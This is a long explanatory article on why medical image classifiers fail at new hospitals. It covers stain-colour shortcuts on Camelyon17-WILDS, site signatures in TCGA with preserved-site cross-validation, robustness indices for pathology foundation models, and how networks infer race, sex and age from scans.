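The slides come from CAMELYON17, an earlier collection of 1,000 slides. Pathologists outlined the tumour in detail on only 50 of them, according to *A generalized deep learning framework for whole-slide image segmentation and analysis*. Litjens, Bandi and colleagues (2018), who described the collection in *1399 H&E-stained sentinel lymph node sections of breast cancer patients*, worked at five pathology laboratories, two in Nijmegen and one each in Utrecht, Hengelo and Arnhem. Some of the hospitals used different scanners. In the predecessor collection, CAMELYON16, one Nijmegen hospital used a 3DHISTECH scanner and Utrecht used a Hamamatsu one, according to *Head and Neck Cancer Detection in Digitized Whole-Slide Histology*.

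For *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2021) cut the 50 outlined slides, ten from each hospital, into patches of 96 × 96 pixels. Each pixel covers about one micrometre, so a patch is just under a tenth of a millimetre wide. They labelled a patch as tumour if at least one of its central 32 × 32 pixels lay inside a pathologist's outline, and as normal if none did and at least 20% of that central square was normal tissue. They discarded patches that met neither condition. They kept nearly all the tumour patches and drew normal ones at random until the numbers matched for each hospital and each part of the data.

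| Part of the data | Hospitals | Slides | Patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | three | 30 | 302,436 |
| In-distribution validation | the same three | the same 30 | 33,560 |
| Validation hospital | a fourth | 10 | 34,904 |
| Test hospital | a fifth | 10 | 85,054 |

The test hospital is the one whose patches looked most unlike the others. Koh and colleagues picked it for that reason.

### Accuracy at the two held-out hospitals

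Koh and colleagues trained a DenseNet-121, a common image network, ten times from random starting weights. The runs differed only in the random seed, which sets those weights and the order of the images. From each run, they kept the version that was most accurate at the validation hospital. Average accuracy was 93.2% (standard deviation 5.2 points) on held-out patches from the training hospitals and 70.3% (standard deviation 6.4 points) at the test hospital. Guessing would score 50% because the classes are balanced, so the networks' advantage over guessing fell by more than half, from 43.2 to 20.3 points.

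That result is several years old, but the same type of network still fails in the same way. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (Vadlamani, Chang and colleagues, 2026) trained a DenseNet-121 as the starting point for a statistical method that estimates how common tumour is. The network scored 96.6% in-distribution, 78.7% at one held-out hospital and 67.3% at the other. Its average prediction across the two held-out hospitals was 0.339, although half the patches contained tumour, which suggests it missed tumour more often than it raised false alarms.

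| Study, and data used to choose the final network | Training hospitals | Validation hospital | Test hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koh and colleagues, validation hospital | 93.2% | 84.9% | 70.3% |
| Koh and colleagues, training hospitals | 98.7% | not reported | 65.8% |
| Vadlamani and colleagues, training hospitals | 96.6% | 78.7% | 67.3% |

The middle row represents a developer who has no outside data. That developer would tune the network on patches from the training hospitals and report 98.7%, with a standard deviation of only 0.1 between runs, but the network would score 65.8% at the test hospital.

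### Why balanced hospitals do not protect the model

Ranking Camelyon17-WILDS patches by hospital alone would give an AUROC of exactly 0.5, so the networks must be using something that separates tumour from normal patches at the training hospitals but stops working at others.

Stain colour fits that description. *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* (Gao, Sagawa and colleagues, 2023) plots separate colour histograms for tumour and normal patches from each training hospital. The average colours of the two classes differed, so a network could lower its training error by applying a threshold to patch colour. Some of this difference is probably biological. Lymphocytes, the small immune cells that fill a healthy node, consist mostly of nucleus and stain blue-purple, while cancer cells have more of the pink-staining material around the nucleus. But the right threshold depends on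 how the laboratory stains its slides.

Suppose a colour score averages 40 in normal patches and 60 in tumour patches, and the network puts its threshold at 50. A new hospital's stain adds 30 points to every score. The averages there are 70 and 90, so the network calls nearly every patch tumour and its accuracy falls to about 50%.

In the example, all the scores shift together, so the AUROC is unchanged and the new hospital only has to move the threshold. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues, 2026) reports a worse failure. A ResNet-18, another common network, was trained from scratch with five seeds. Its AUROC was about 0.998 in-distribution but averaged 0.754 at a held-out hospital, so the networks ranked many patches within that hospital in the wrong order. This can happen if a network combines colour with other features in ways that only work for the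 stains it has seen. For instance, it might recognise a hospital's palette and apply a rule that suits that hospital, and we can't predict which rule an unfamiliar palette will trigger.

Aguilar and colleagues also have the best evidence that colour is the cause. When they standardised the stain colours and changed nothing else, the AUROC returned to 0.984 and the variation between seeds shrank about sixty-fold. Networks trained from different seeds had apparently learned to use colour in different ways, all of which worked equally well on the training hospitals.

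### Three hospitals are a sample of three

Gao and colleagues sort image features by two properties. A feature is robust if it predicts the label across the whole population of hospitals, and domain-dependent if its distribution varies from hospital to hospital. Features that are domain-dependent but not robust are spurious.

| | Varies between hospitals | Does not vary between hospitals |
|---|---|---|
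| **Predicts tumour at new hospitals** | tissue changes that go with cancer stage | general appearance of tumour cells |
| **Does not predict tumour at new hospitals** | stain colour | orientation of the patch |

The top left cell is needed because hospitals treat different patients. At two of the training hospitals, most patients had cancer at stage pN1, which means limited spread to the lymph nodes. At the third, nearly half had the more advanced stage pN2. Stage affects what the tumour looks like, so a model that ignored everything that differs between hospitals would ignore useful information about the tumour as well as differences in staining.

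Stain colour is unrelated to cancer stage across the population of all hospitals, but the two can line up by chance in a sample of three. Suppose each hospital has either an early or a late stage mix, and its slides have ten yes-or-no colour traits, each settled by a coin toss. With three hospitals, the chance that a given trait matches stage perfectly, in one direction or the other, is one in four, and the chance that at least one of the ten does is 94%. With ten hospitals, the latter chance falls to about 2%. Adding more patches from the same three hospitals does not change these odds, because all patches from a hospital share the same coin tosses.

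Gao and colleagues call this the finite-domain effect and prove a version of it for linear regression. Each hospital d has a vector of robust attributes and a vector of spurious ones, drawn independently with variance τ² per attribute, and each image shows them with added noise of variance σ². The outcome depends on the robust attributes through coefficients β. Let D be the number of training hospitals, p the total number of attributes that vary between hospitals, and γ² = τ²/σ². If D is smaller than p, the model's expected squared error at a new hospital exceeds that of the best possible linear model by at least

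τ²‖β‖² · γ²/(1 + γ²) · (1 − D/p).

The proof assumes unlimited images from every hospital, so collecting more images from the same hospitals would not reduce this error. With p = 30, the last factor falls from 0.9 with three hospitals to 0.8 with six. In simulations with 505 such attributes and 100,000 images, the error also fell slowly as Gao and colleagues added hospitals.

The theorem does not apply directly to Camelyon17-WILDS. In the linear model, hospitals differ in their average outcome, and the regression uses spurious attributes to infer which average applies. Balancing tumour and normal patches within each hospital removes that difference, so a colour trait shared by all of a hospital's patches could not predict tumour by itself.

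The accident may instead happen between slides. Koh and colleagues balanced each hospital but not each slide. Koyun (2026), in *PRISM*, found that most tumour patches at a hospital come from two or three of its roughly ten slides. Dividing the data so that no slide appeared in two parts would have left one part with 0.1% tumour patches and another with 83%. Differences in tumour size help to explain this. A deposit 2 millimetres across, the threshold for a macro-metastasis, covers roughly 4,000 of the squares that determine the labels, while one 0.2 millimetres across, the limit for "isolated tumour cells", covers about 40.

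Stain also varies from slide to slide. If the two slides with most of a hospital's tumour happen to be a little paler than the others, paleness predicts tumour in thousands of training patches. This is the same argument as for hospitals, except that most of the tumour comes from perhaps six to nine slides rather than three hospitals. It is unclear how much of the networks' reliance on colour comes from such accidents and how much from the real colour difference between lymphocytes and cancer cells, because the histograms would look similar in both cases.

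### Weak points of the benchmark

The drop in accuracy from 93.2% to 70.3% compares results on different tissue, so some of it may arise because the test hospital's slides are harder to read, as Koh and colleagues point out. To check, they moved one of that hospital's ten slides into the training data and tested on the remaining nine. Accuracy on those nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%, although the added slide held only about 6% of the test patches, which is under 2% of the training set. The nine test slides were the same in both cases, so at least 12 points of the loss must come from the unfamiliar hospital. The true figure is probably higher, because one slide is a poor substitute for full training data from that hospital. But they tried only one slide, chosen at random, and the standard deviation between runs grew to 9.8 points.

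The in-distribution score is also too high. The validation patches come from the same 30 slides as the training patches, and Koh and colleagues cut patches every 32 pixels, so neighbours share two thirds of their area. Nearly all tumour patches stayed in the data, and only about a tenth of the patches from these slides went to validation, so most tumour patches in the validation set must overlap with one in the training set. A network that recognised individual slides would do well on this test. Koyun, who also had to split the data by patch, reports in-distribution results only as an upper bound.

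Results also depend on which hospital is held out. Koh and colleagues' networks scored 84.9% at the validation hospital, almost 15 points more than at the test hospital, partly because the team kept the version that did best at the validation hospital. Vadlamani and colleagues chose their network on in-distribution data, which makes their comparison fairer, and still found a difference of 11 points. The 70% score at the test hospital therefore comes from a hospital selected for looking unusual, and performance might drop less at an average new hospital. Koyun avoids relying on one hospital by training on each of the five and testing on each of the others, which gives 20 pairs. In those tests, a model's calibration depended mostly on which hospital it was tested on.

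Results vary so much between random seeds that a comparison based on a few runs can reliably detect only large differences. With a standard deviation of 6.4 points, two methods run three times each would have to differ by about ten points for the difference to exceed two standard errors. With ten runs each, about six points would be enough. Koh and colleagues ask for ten runs on this dataset and three on most of the others in their collection. They used ten runs per method when they found that three training methods designed for such shifts did no better than standard training. All 85,054 test patches come from ten slides, which adds uncertainty that more runs cannot reduce.

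Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) suspected in *Accuracy on the Line* that this similarity between patches was one reason for the erratic results. They tested this on photographs of everyday objects by replacing many images with altered copies of a few. Out-of-distribution accuracy varied much more when they did this to the test set than when they did it to the training set.

The researchers mainly studied how well in-distribution accuracy predicts accuracy elsewhere. For satellite images from later years, the relationship was almost linear, so a developer could improve accuracy on those images by improving in-distribution accuracy. This relationship did not hold on Camelyon17-WILDS, where networks with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% to 95% at the test hospital. The spread remained wide after the researchers averaged ten runs of each type of network,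 and pretraining on everyday photographs did not make the relationship tighter.

*ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) compared networks that differed only in their random seeds, and in some cases those that did better at the new hospital did worse at the training hospitals. One would expect this if a cue such as colour helps at the training hospitals but misleads at the new one. In that case, a developer who picks the network with the best score at the training hospitals may be picking the one that relies most on the cue. Similarly, Koh and colleagues found that some of their networks did well everywhere, but they could not reliably identify those networks from the training and validation data.

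All five hospitals are in one country and contributed to one research project. *Evidence Field for Histopathology* (2026) uses the same three hospitals for training and the other two for evaluation, and describes its results as hospital tests within CAMELYON. These tests count as external validation, but they don't test a model on patients from another country or against outlines drawn by another team.

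Camelyon17-WILDS cannot test fairness, because its metadata give the hospital and slide for each patch but not the patient's age, race or any other demographic attribute. Adding these attributes would not help much, because the 50 slides come from at most 50 patients. Balancing the data makes accuracy easy to interpret but also removes differences in prevalence, so the benchmark cannot reveal the kind of shortcut that inflated the pneumonia results. Large tumours supply most of the tumour patches, so a model could miss nearly every small deposit and lose very little accuracy.

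Finally, these low scores come from networks that started with random weights. The benchmark's main leaderboard requires this and bars techniques aimed at colour, to isolate the effect of the training algorithm. Developers outside the competition can start from a pretrained model. Gao and colleagues took CLIP, a large general-purpose model trained on images and their captions, and trained it further on the three Camelyon17 hospitals in the standard way. It scored 99.5% in-distribution and 96.0% at the test hospital, without any adjustment for stain. The number of hospitals was the same, so features learned from other images must have made the network less dependent on incidental characteristics of these three. High accuracy at one more Dutch hospital does not show whether the features still encode where a slide came from, or whether a model would use that information if the hospital did predict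 the diagnosis.

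## Do pathology foundation models still record which hospital made the slide?

Pathology foundation models still record which hospital made the slide. They train on large numbers of unlabelled tissue patches and learn to turn any new patch into a list of features. In tests published in 2025 and 2026, simple probes used those features to identify the source hospital for about 90% or more of patches. The problem is older than these models, and the best evidence of how it distorts published results comes from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public collection of more than 20,000 slide images from 24 types of tumour, with genetic and clinical data on the same patients.

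### Recognising the hospital in The Cancer Genome Atlas

Each TCGA slide has a barcode that begins with a code for the site that submitted the tissue (*Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks*, 2026). Each code stands for one institution and one type of cancer (*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance*, 2026). A network that inferred the code from the image could therefore identify the cancer type without using the tumour.

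Patients with the same type of cancer also differ between hospitals. Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, studied more than 3,000 TCGA patients across six cancers: breast, colorectal, kidney, head and neck, and two types of lung cancer. Tumour stage varied between hospitals in all six. Only two of the hospitals compared for breast cancer had a majority of patients whose disease progressed within three years.

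A network trained to tell which hospital had submitted a slide separated one hospital from the rest with an average AUROC of 0.964 to 0.998, depending on the cancer. A network that received only clinical data about the patients averaged 0.623, so differences between patients explain little of the first network's performance.

The researchers then tried several kinds of colour normalisation, which adjusts all slides towards a common palette, and also converted the slides to grey. The AUROC still averaged more than 0.850 with every method. Normalisation reduced some differences in average colour but had little effect on texture, which they measured by how often pixels of given brightness lie next to each other.

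Howard and colleagues showed in a simulation that a small colour difference is enough for a network to tell slides apart. They used slides from one hospital, the University of Pittsburgh, and raised the hue, saturation and brightness of 23 of them by up to 5%. A network separated these from 46 unaltered slides with an AUROC of 1.00, and still reached 0.934 after the most effective normalisation.

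### Keeping each hospital in one fold

In ordinary cross-validation, a developer splits the patients into equal groups called folds, trains the model on all but one fold, tests it on the remaining fold, and repeats until every fold has been the test set. Patients from the same hospital usually end up in several folds, so a hospital shortcut learned in training also raises the test score.

Howard and colleagues proposed preserved-site cross-validation, which works as follows.

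1. For each hospital, count the patients with each value of the outcome, such as mutated and not mutated.
2. Assign every hospital, with all its patients, to exactly one of k folds.
3. Of all such assignments, choose the one with the smallest error Σ (N(c, f) − N(f)/k)². Here N(c, f) is the number of patients in fold c with outcome f, N(f) is the total number with that outcome, and the sum runs over all folds and outcomes.
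4. Train and test as in ordinary cross-validation.

The third step is needed because assigning hospitals at random could put most of the mutated tumours in one fold. Suppose four hospitals supply 300 patients, 60 of them with a mutation, to be split into two folds (k = 2). Hospital A has 30 mutated cases among 100 patients, B has 10 among 100, C has 20 among 50, and D has none among 50. Each fold should have 30 patients with the mutation and 120 without. Pairing A with D and B with C achieves this exactly, so the error is 0. Pairing A with B and C with D puts 40 patients with the mutation and 160 without in one fold, and 20 with and 80 without in the other, for an error of 2 × (10² + 40²) = 3,400.

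With three folds, the method matched the balance of ordinary cross-validation perfectly for 32 of the 58 outcomes tested. It left serious imbalances for seven, all in colorectal cancer, where fewer hospitals had contributed.

The average AUROC fell by 0.069 when all of a hospital's slides were kept in the same fold. Of the 56 outcomes that networks could predict under ordinary cross-validation, 20 could no longer be predicted significantly better than chance.

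| Cancer | Predicted outcome | AUROC, ordinary | AUROC, preserved-site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast | genetic ancestry | 0.798 | 0.507 |
| Colorectal | genetic ancestry | 0.883 | 0.795 |
| Head and neck | RHOA mutation | 0.733 | 0.470 |
| Lung, squamous cell | progression within three years | 0.589 | 0.485 |
| Lung, adenocarcinoma | stage | 0.599 | 0.521 |

Most of the predictions that collapsed had no obvious basis in the tissue. Accuracy barely changed for outcomes that pathologists can see under the microscope, including tumour grade, hormone receptors in breast cancer, and the distinction between its lobular and ductal forms. Several mutations, including TP53 in three of the cancers, also remained predictable. Unfamiliar staining could explain some of the loss, because preserved-site cross-validation always tests on new hospitals. Camelyon17-WILDS showed that networks lose accuracy at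 a new hospital even when the hospital is unrelated to the diagnosis. But unfamiliar staining should hurt every prediction, so it doesn't easily explain this pattern. Chance may also account for part of the drops, because some of the mutations are rare.

The University of Chicago, the only breast cancer site where most patients had African ancestry (17 of 20), provided a more direct test. Networks trained on other Chicago patients wrongly assigned African ancestry to patches from the three patients without it significantly more often than networks that had never trained on Chicago slides. Three patients is a very small sample, but a hospital shortcut would produce this error. It also means that a model predicting survival could infer ancestry from the staining, and its predictions could then reflect any inequality in the care those patients received.

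Preserved-site cross-validation can be too strict. It hides a real biological link that occurs at only one hospital in the collection, because it never trains and tests a network on slides from the same hospital.

### Two versions of the robustness index

Howard and colleagues used networks pretrained on everyday photographs, whereas pathology foundation models train on images of tissue. The largest training set among those discussed here, for a model called Virchow2, has 3.1 million slides. Training on so many stains may not teach a model to disregard them. *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models* (Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens, 2026) explains that the usual training method rewards features that capture any recurring structure in the images. A hospital's stain is one such structure, because it recurs in every patch from that hospital.

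de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten public models on TCGA. They chose five cancers and five contributing centres so that every cancer came from several centres and every centre supplied several cancers, and cut 2,000 patches from the slides. A probe on the models' features identified the centre with an accuracy of 93.2% to 99.3%. The same kind of probe identified the cancer with an accuracy of only 69% to 83%, although some patches may simply not show enough tissue to tell.

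A probe shows that the centre is in the features, but not how prominent it is. To measure that, de Jong and colleagues looked at which patches lie close together in feature space. Their robustness index takes the 50 nearest neighbours of each patch, adds up the counts over all patches, and divides:

R = (neighbours with the same cancer) / (neighbours from the same centre).

A value above 1 means that neighbours share a cancer more often than they share a centre. Of the ten models, only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2. Phikon-v2 scored lowest, at 0.74.

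A later benchmark called PathoROB uses a different formula under the same name. It drops every neighbour that matches on both properties or on neither, because such a neighbour could be close for either reason. With SO for neighbours that have the same biology but come from another hospital, and OS for those with other biology from the same hospital, the index is

RI = SO / (SO + OS),

again with the counts added up over all patches first. It runs from 0 to 1. Suppose a patch of colon cancer from hospital A has these ten neighbours:

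| | From hospital A | From another hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Colon cancer | 3 | 2 |
| Another cancer | 4 | 1 |

The first version gives (3 + 2)/(3 + 4) = 0.71 and the PathoROB version gives 2/(2 + 4) = 0.33. For the same set of neighbours, the first is above 1 exactly when the second is above 0.5. The first is harder to interpret because neighbours that match on both properties move it towards 1. With 30 such neighbours instead of three, it would rise to 0.94, while the PathoROB version would stay at 0.33.

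### Errors that come from the same hospital

de Jong and colleagues also traced individual mistakes. They used a classifier that gives each patch the most common label among its nearest neighbours, so they could see which training patches had caused an error. For this they used only breast and colon cancer, for which all five centres had supplied slides. If the centre made no difference, about a fifth of the misleading neighbours would come from the patch's own centre. The share was higher for every model, and for Phikon-v2 more than 95% of the closest misleading neighbours came from the same centre.

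Unlike most classifiers used in practice, a nearest-neighbour classifier cannot learn to ignore the features that identify the hospital. De Jong and colleagues therefore also tested logistic regression, which learns a weight for each feature. It was more likely to misclassify patches that the nearest-neighbour classifier had got wrong because of the hospital. This is weaker evidence, since a patch with little recognisable tissue would be difficult for both classifiers.

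### PathoROB and its 20 models

Jonah Kömen, de Jong and colleagues published PathoROB in June 2026. It has about 100,000 patches from 34 medical centres, covering 28 biological classes, according to BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute that helped build it. The team could identify the hospital from current models' features with 88% to 98% accuracy. In one case, a classifier confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because the patch came from a hospital that the classifier had associated with healthy tissue.

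Ebbert and Della Corte (2025) report in *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* that the 20 models in the 2025 version of the study scored between 0.463 and 0.877 on the robustness index. Models with more training data tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.692. However, Phikon-v2 trained on about ten times as many patches as its predecessor Phikon and scored lower on de Jong and colleagues' index (0.74 against 0.84). Larger training sets also tend to come with larger models and more varied sources, so the correlation can't show which of these matters.

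Kömen and colleagues then combined stain normalisation of the images with batch correction, which removes systematic differences between hospitals from the features. Accuracy still dropped when the hospital changed, though BIFOLD calls the reduction in risk substantial.

Developers have begun to use the PathoROB benchmark as a selling point. *Atlas 2* (2026) presents a family of encoders as the most robust available. Their developer, Aignostics, also helped to create PathoROB, and Grisi and colleagues did not include Atlas 2 in their later comparison of 20 encoders. The claim would be stronger if an outside group confirmed it.

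### A margin for every patch

The PathoROB index leaves out many patches, a problem that matters most on its lymph-node data, which come from the same Camelyon collection as the benchmark in the last section. On these data, the index is calculated from each patch's 11 nearest neighbours. For most patches, every neighbour matches the patch on both tumour status and hospital or on neither, so the patch doesn't affect the score. Grisi and colleagues found that only 10% to 46% of patches contributed, depending on the encoder, so two encoders' scores can be based on different patches.

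Their alternative, the cross-confounder robustness margin (CRoMa), searches outwards from each patch until it has found five neighbours of each informative kind. If a is the average distance to the five nearest SO neighbours and b the average distance to the five nearest OS neighbours, the margin is

CRoMa = (b − a) / (b + a).

The margin lies between −1 and 1, and a positive value means that matching tissue from another hospital is closer than different tissue from the same hospital. At a margin of 0.20, b is 1.5 times a. At −0.44, b is about 0.39 times a.

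| Encoder | Hospital identified | PathoROB index | Median margin | Patches with a margin of 0 or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 95.7% | 0.806 | 0.20 | 12.9% |
| GenBio-PathFM | 92.7% | 0.842 | 0.19 | 9.2% |
| UNI2-h | 98.6% | 0.515 | 0.04 | 37.0% |
| Phikon-v2 | 99.9% | 0.019 | −0.21 | 93.2% |
| Hibou-L | 100% | 0.013 | −0.44 | 99.3% |
| DINOv2-B (everyday photographs) | 91.2% | 0.561 | 0.05 | 34.5% |

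In the lymph-node collection, two hospitals supplied equal numbers of tumour and normal patches. Thirteen of the 20 pathology encoders had a positive median margin on these patches, but the average margin on the worst tenth was negative for every encoder. This collection is the hardest of the three. Across the other two, only one median margin was negative, but the average margin on the worst tenth was still negative for every encoder.

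The last row, DINOv2-B, is a control trained only on everyday photographs. Its median margin is still higher than those of 11 of the 20 pathology encoders, but it was worse than all of them at telling tumour from normal tissue (91.9%, against 92.6% to 98.8%). Pretraining on pathology slides thus improved the biological features in every case, but in about half of them it also made the hospital more prominent.

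Some encoders had also been trained on slides from the test collections. Midnight-12k, which was trained only on TCGA, ranked seventh on the lymph-node patches and first on the TCGA patches. This overlap may explain part of its higher rank on TCGA, but it also ranked first on oesophageal tissue, and other models trained on TCGA did not gain the same advantage.

### Does an encoded hospital change the diagnosis?

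A classifier may not use the hospital information encoded in its features, so neither a probe nor an index proves that it relies on that information. The indices also measure little beyond this encoding. Across the 20 encoders, the accuracy of the hospital probe predicted the ranking by median margin almost perfectly (rank correlation −0.94), and it predicted the ranking by PathoROB index just as well.

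Evidence from ordinary diagnostic tasks is mixed. Meseguer, del Amor and Naranjo (2025), in *Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping*, compared eight encoders on 621 slides of six kinds of skin tumour from hospitals in Valencia and Granada, which used scanners from different makers. Encoders whose features clustered more by hospital tended to diagnose less accurately. Clustering explained 43% of the variation in accuracy for a simple similarity-based classifier and 35% for one that learned how much weight to give each patch. With only eight encoders, neither correlation would be statistically significant at the 5% level. PLIP clustered most by hospital and was also the least accurate, but it was trained on pathology images posted on Twitter and may simply be a weak encoder.

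Ebbert and Della Corte found cases where encoders that recorded a slide's identity more strongly also diagnosed cancer better. Their prostate benchmark has nine slides from nine patients, all from Radboud in the Netherlands, so it tests whether encoders record the slide, not the hospital. They tested seven encoders on grading cancer in small patches. A probe identified the slide with 81% to 90% accuracy, compared with 11% by chance. Grading accuracy was 20 to 27 points lower on unfamiliar slides than on familiar ones. HistoEncoder, which had trained on prostate tissue, encoded the slide most strongly but was also the most accurate on unfamiliar slides, at 59.7%. Virchow2 encoded it less than most and scored 47.2%. HistoEncoder worked on larger patches than the others, which may have helped. Slides from different patients also differ in biology as well as staining, so a good encoder should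 tell some of them apart.

Grisi and colleagues came closer to measuring reliance, with an experiment first developed for PathoROB. They trained simple classifiers on frozen features while raising the correlation between hospital and diagnosis from 0 to 1, much as the photoacoustic study had done with its two devices. They kept the size of the training set and the totals for each class and hospital fixed. They then tested the classifiers on balanced data from the same hospitals and measured the share of above-chance accuracy that was lost. In a two-class task, a fall from 60% to 50% loses all of it, while a fall from 95% to 79% loses about a third.

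Encoders with higher median margins lost less, with a rank correlation of 0.88 on lymph nodes and 0.93 on both other collections. The PathoROB index predicted the losses about as well. The features were identical at every step of the experiment, so the hospital was as easy to recover when its correlation with the diagnosis was 0 as when it was 1. As with the devices, an encoded hospital became a shortcut once the training data linked it to the diagnosis.

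The correlation between margin and accuracy loss was weaker at hospitals that had supplied no training slides, ranging from 0.64 to 0.85. A classifier can lose accuracy at these hospitals for reasons unrelated to the shortcut, so the margin does not replace external validation. The margin also tracked accuracy loss less closely for models that summarise a whole slide. On 1,000 prostate biopsies from two centres, PRISM was the only one of four such models with a positive median margin, but it lost 7.8% of its advantage over chance, slightly more than the 6.5% lost by MOOZY, whose median margin was slightly negative.

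*Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, a study of soft-tissue tumours, reports more favourable results. It varied stain and scanner under controlled conditions, and several foundation models showed "encouraging robustness", particularly when the training data included a few slides with varied stains. This is compatible with the other findings, because a model can perform well on slides with new colours and still support a shortcut when colour predicts the label.

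Some developers would accept a model that encodes the hospital and leave the final classifier to correct for it. De Jong and colleagues doubt that this can work without bias. Hospitals treat different patients, so features that identify the hospital are likely to overlap with features that identify the disease, and removing one would damage the other. Fine-tuning the encoder may work better. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) reports that this raised the average PathoROB index of ten models from 0.72 to 0.87 and also improved their performance on other tasks.

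## How can a model read race, sex and age from an image?

Neural networks can estimate sex and age from many kinds of scan, largely because both affect anatomy in ways doctors know. They can also predict a patient's self-reported race, with an AUROC of up to 0.99 on chest X-rays. Radiologists know of no sign of race on an X-ray, and researchers have ruled out several explanations without finding a complete one.

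### What a race label records

*AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) treats race as a social category that combines how others see a person with how the person identifies. The study used self-reported race. Researchers usually get such labels from hospital records. For example, *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (Duffy, Clarke and colleagues, 2022) took its labels from electronic health records without asking the patients again.

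Race categories differ between studies. Gichoya and colleagues left out Hispanic patients because their data sets recorded them inconsistently. *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology* (Chen, Verma and colleagues, 2026) uses "Hispanic or Latino" as one of five exclusive groups, so a patient who is both Black and Hispanic counts as only one of the two. Many labels are also missing. Race is unknown for 28% of patients in the CheXpert X-rays.

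Race is not a biological variable, and people within one racial group differ more genetically than the groups differ from each other. But groups can still differ on average in things that affect an image, such as skin pigment, diet, working conditions, illness and access to care. A network can predict race from these average differences alone, so its accuracy is not evidence that race is a biological category. In Chen and colleagues' data, networks did little better than chance at identifying the group "Other", which combined American Indians, Pacific Islanders and everyone else without a category of their own.

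### Race from X-rays, CT scans and mammograms

Gichoya and colleagues trained networks to predict race from chest X-rays, using three collections with about 209,000 patients: MIMIC-CXR from Boston, CheXpert from Stanford and a private one from Emory University in Atlanta. They tested each network on the two collections it had not been trained on, and repeated the experiment with other kinds of image. The table gives the results for recognising Black patients.

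| Image | AUROC, same collection | AUROC, other collections |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 0.94 to 0.99 | 0.96 to 0.98 |
| Chest CT | 0.96 | 0.87 and 0.90 |
| Neck X-ray | 0.92 | not tested |
| Hand X-ray | 0.91 | not tested |
| Mammogram | 0.81 | not tested |

The X-ray results are the most secure, because the CT networks were trained on only 512 patients and one of the two outside CT collections had just 23 Black patients. For Asian patients, the AUROC on outside X-rays was somewhat lower, between 0.91 and 0.97. An earlier study by Jabbour and colleagues reached an AUROC of only 0.66 on 1,296 chest X-rays. Gichoya and colleagues suspect the training method explains that lower score, because Jabbour and colleagues retrained only the last layers of a network on the new hospital's images.

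### Explanations that failed

Body build and breast density seem to explain little of the models' ability to predict race from images. Body mass index alone predicted race with an AUROC of 0.55, and the X-ray networks still scored 0.92 to 0.99 among patients of similar body mass index. For mammograms, breast density predicted race with an AUROC of 0.54 alone and 0.61 together with age.

Disease did not explain much either. The diagnostic labels predicted race with an AUROC of at most 0.61, and a model that combined age, sex, disease and body build reached 0.65. Among X-rays with no abnormal finding, the network recognised Black patients as well as it did in the whole collection (0.949 against 0.940). After training on data with equal disease rates, the AUROC fell to 0.75, which fits less well with the other results. Balancing a data set usually means discarding images, so a smaller training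 set may account for some of that drop.

Bone density differs on average between Black and white Americans, and bone is bright on an X-ray, so a model could use brightness to predict race. The researchers tested this by clipping the brightest pixels, and the AUROC for predicting race stayed at about 0.95. They could not check whether some bone remained visible.

They then degraded the images. A low-pass filter keeps coarse shapes and removes fine detail, while a high-pass filter does the reverse. Networks could predict race from either version, even after high-pass filtering so strong that the radiologists on the team could not tell that the picture was an X-ray. Shrinking the images to 160 × 160 pixels left the AUROC above 0.95, and even at 4 × 4 pixels it was better than chance. The signal had no clear location. In most cases, networks predicted race almost as well from one ninth of the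 image as from all of it.

Gichoya and colleagues could not identify any feature that explained how well their models predicted race. Their tests rule out simple versions of each explanation better than detailed ones. For instance, body mass index doesn't measure where a person carries fat and muscle, which an X-ray shows. A network could combine many small differences of this kind, none of which predicts race well alone.

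### Anatomy

Anatomy is the most obvious source of information about sex and age. Men's and women's hearts differ in structure, and hearts change as people get older. Duffy and colleagues trained a network on 99,909 heart ultrasound videos from Stanford and tested it at Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles. It predicted sex with an AUROC of 0.85, and its age estimates were off by nine years on average.

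Photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, also contain this information. Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017) predicted age, sex, smoking and blood pressure from them in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*. Retinal pigment varies with ancestry, so a network could use colour to recognise race. But Coyner, Singh and colleagues (2021) predicted race from black-and-white maps of the blood vessels in *Not Color Blind*, so pigment is only part of the explanation, unless the software that draws the maps leaves traces of it.

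In *Understanding Sources of Demographic Predictability in Brain MRI*, Avci, Achara and colleagues (2026) tried to separate anatomy from the effects of the scanner. They converted each scan into an image that kept the anatomy but suppressed differences in contrast, and a list of numbers mainly describing the contrast. They trained separate networks on each version, using three public collections combined. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies for each group, so guessing between two groups scores 0.50.

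| Input | Sex, balanced accuracy | Race (Black or white), balanced accuracy | Age, average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scan | 0.96 | 0.91 | 3.9 years |
| Mainly anatomy | 0.96 | 0.93 | 4.4 years |
| Mainly contrast | 0.78 | 0.68 | 5.2 years |

The age result for contrast is weaker than it looks because the collections differed so much in age. Participants averaged 29 years old in one collection, and 72 and 75 in the other two. A network that recognised the collection and guessed its average age would be wrong by about 5.4 years, assuming ages follow a bell curve. When Avci and colleagues trained on one collection and tested on another, scores for predicting race from contrast fell to between 0.50 and 0.70, while scores for predicting it from anatomy stayed between 0.82 and 0.99.

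The separation was incomplete. The scanner and protocol could still be identified from the anatomical images 42.5% of the time, compared with 7% by chance. Anatomical differences between groups of volunteers also need not be inborn, since illness, living conditions and how a study recruits people can all produce them.

### Acquisition settings and the hospital

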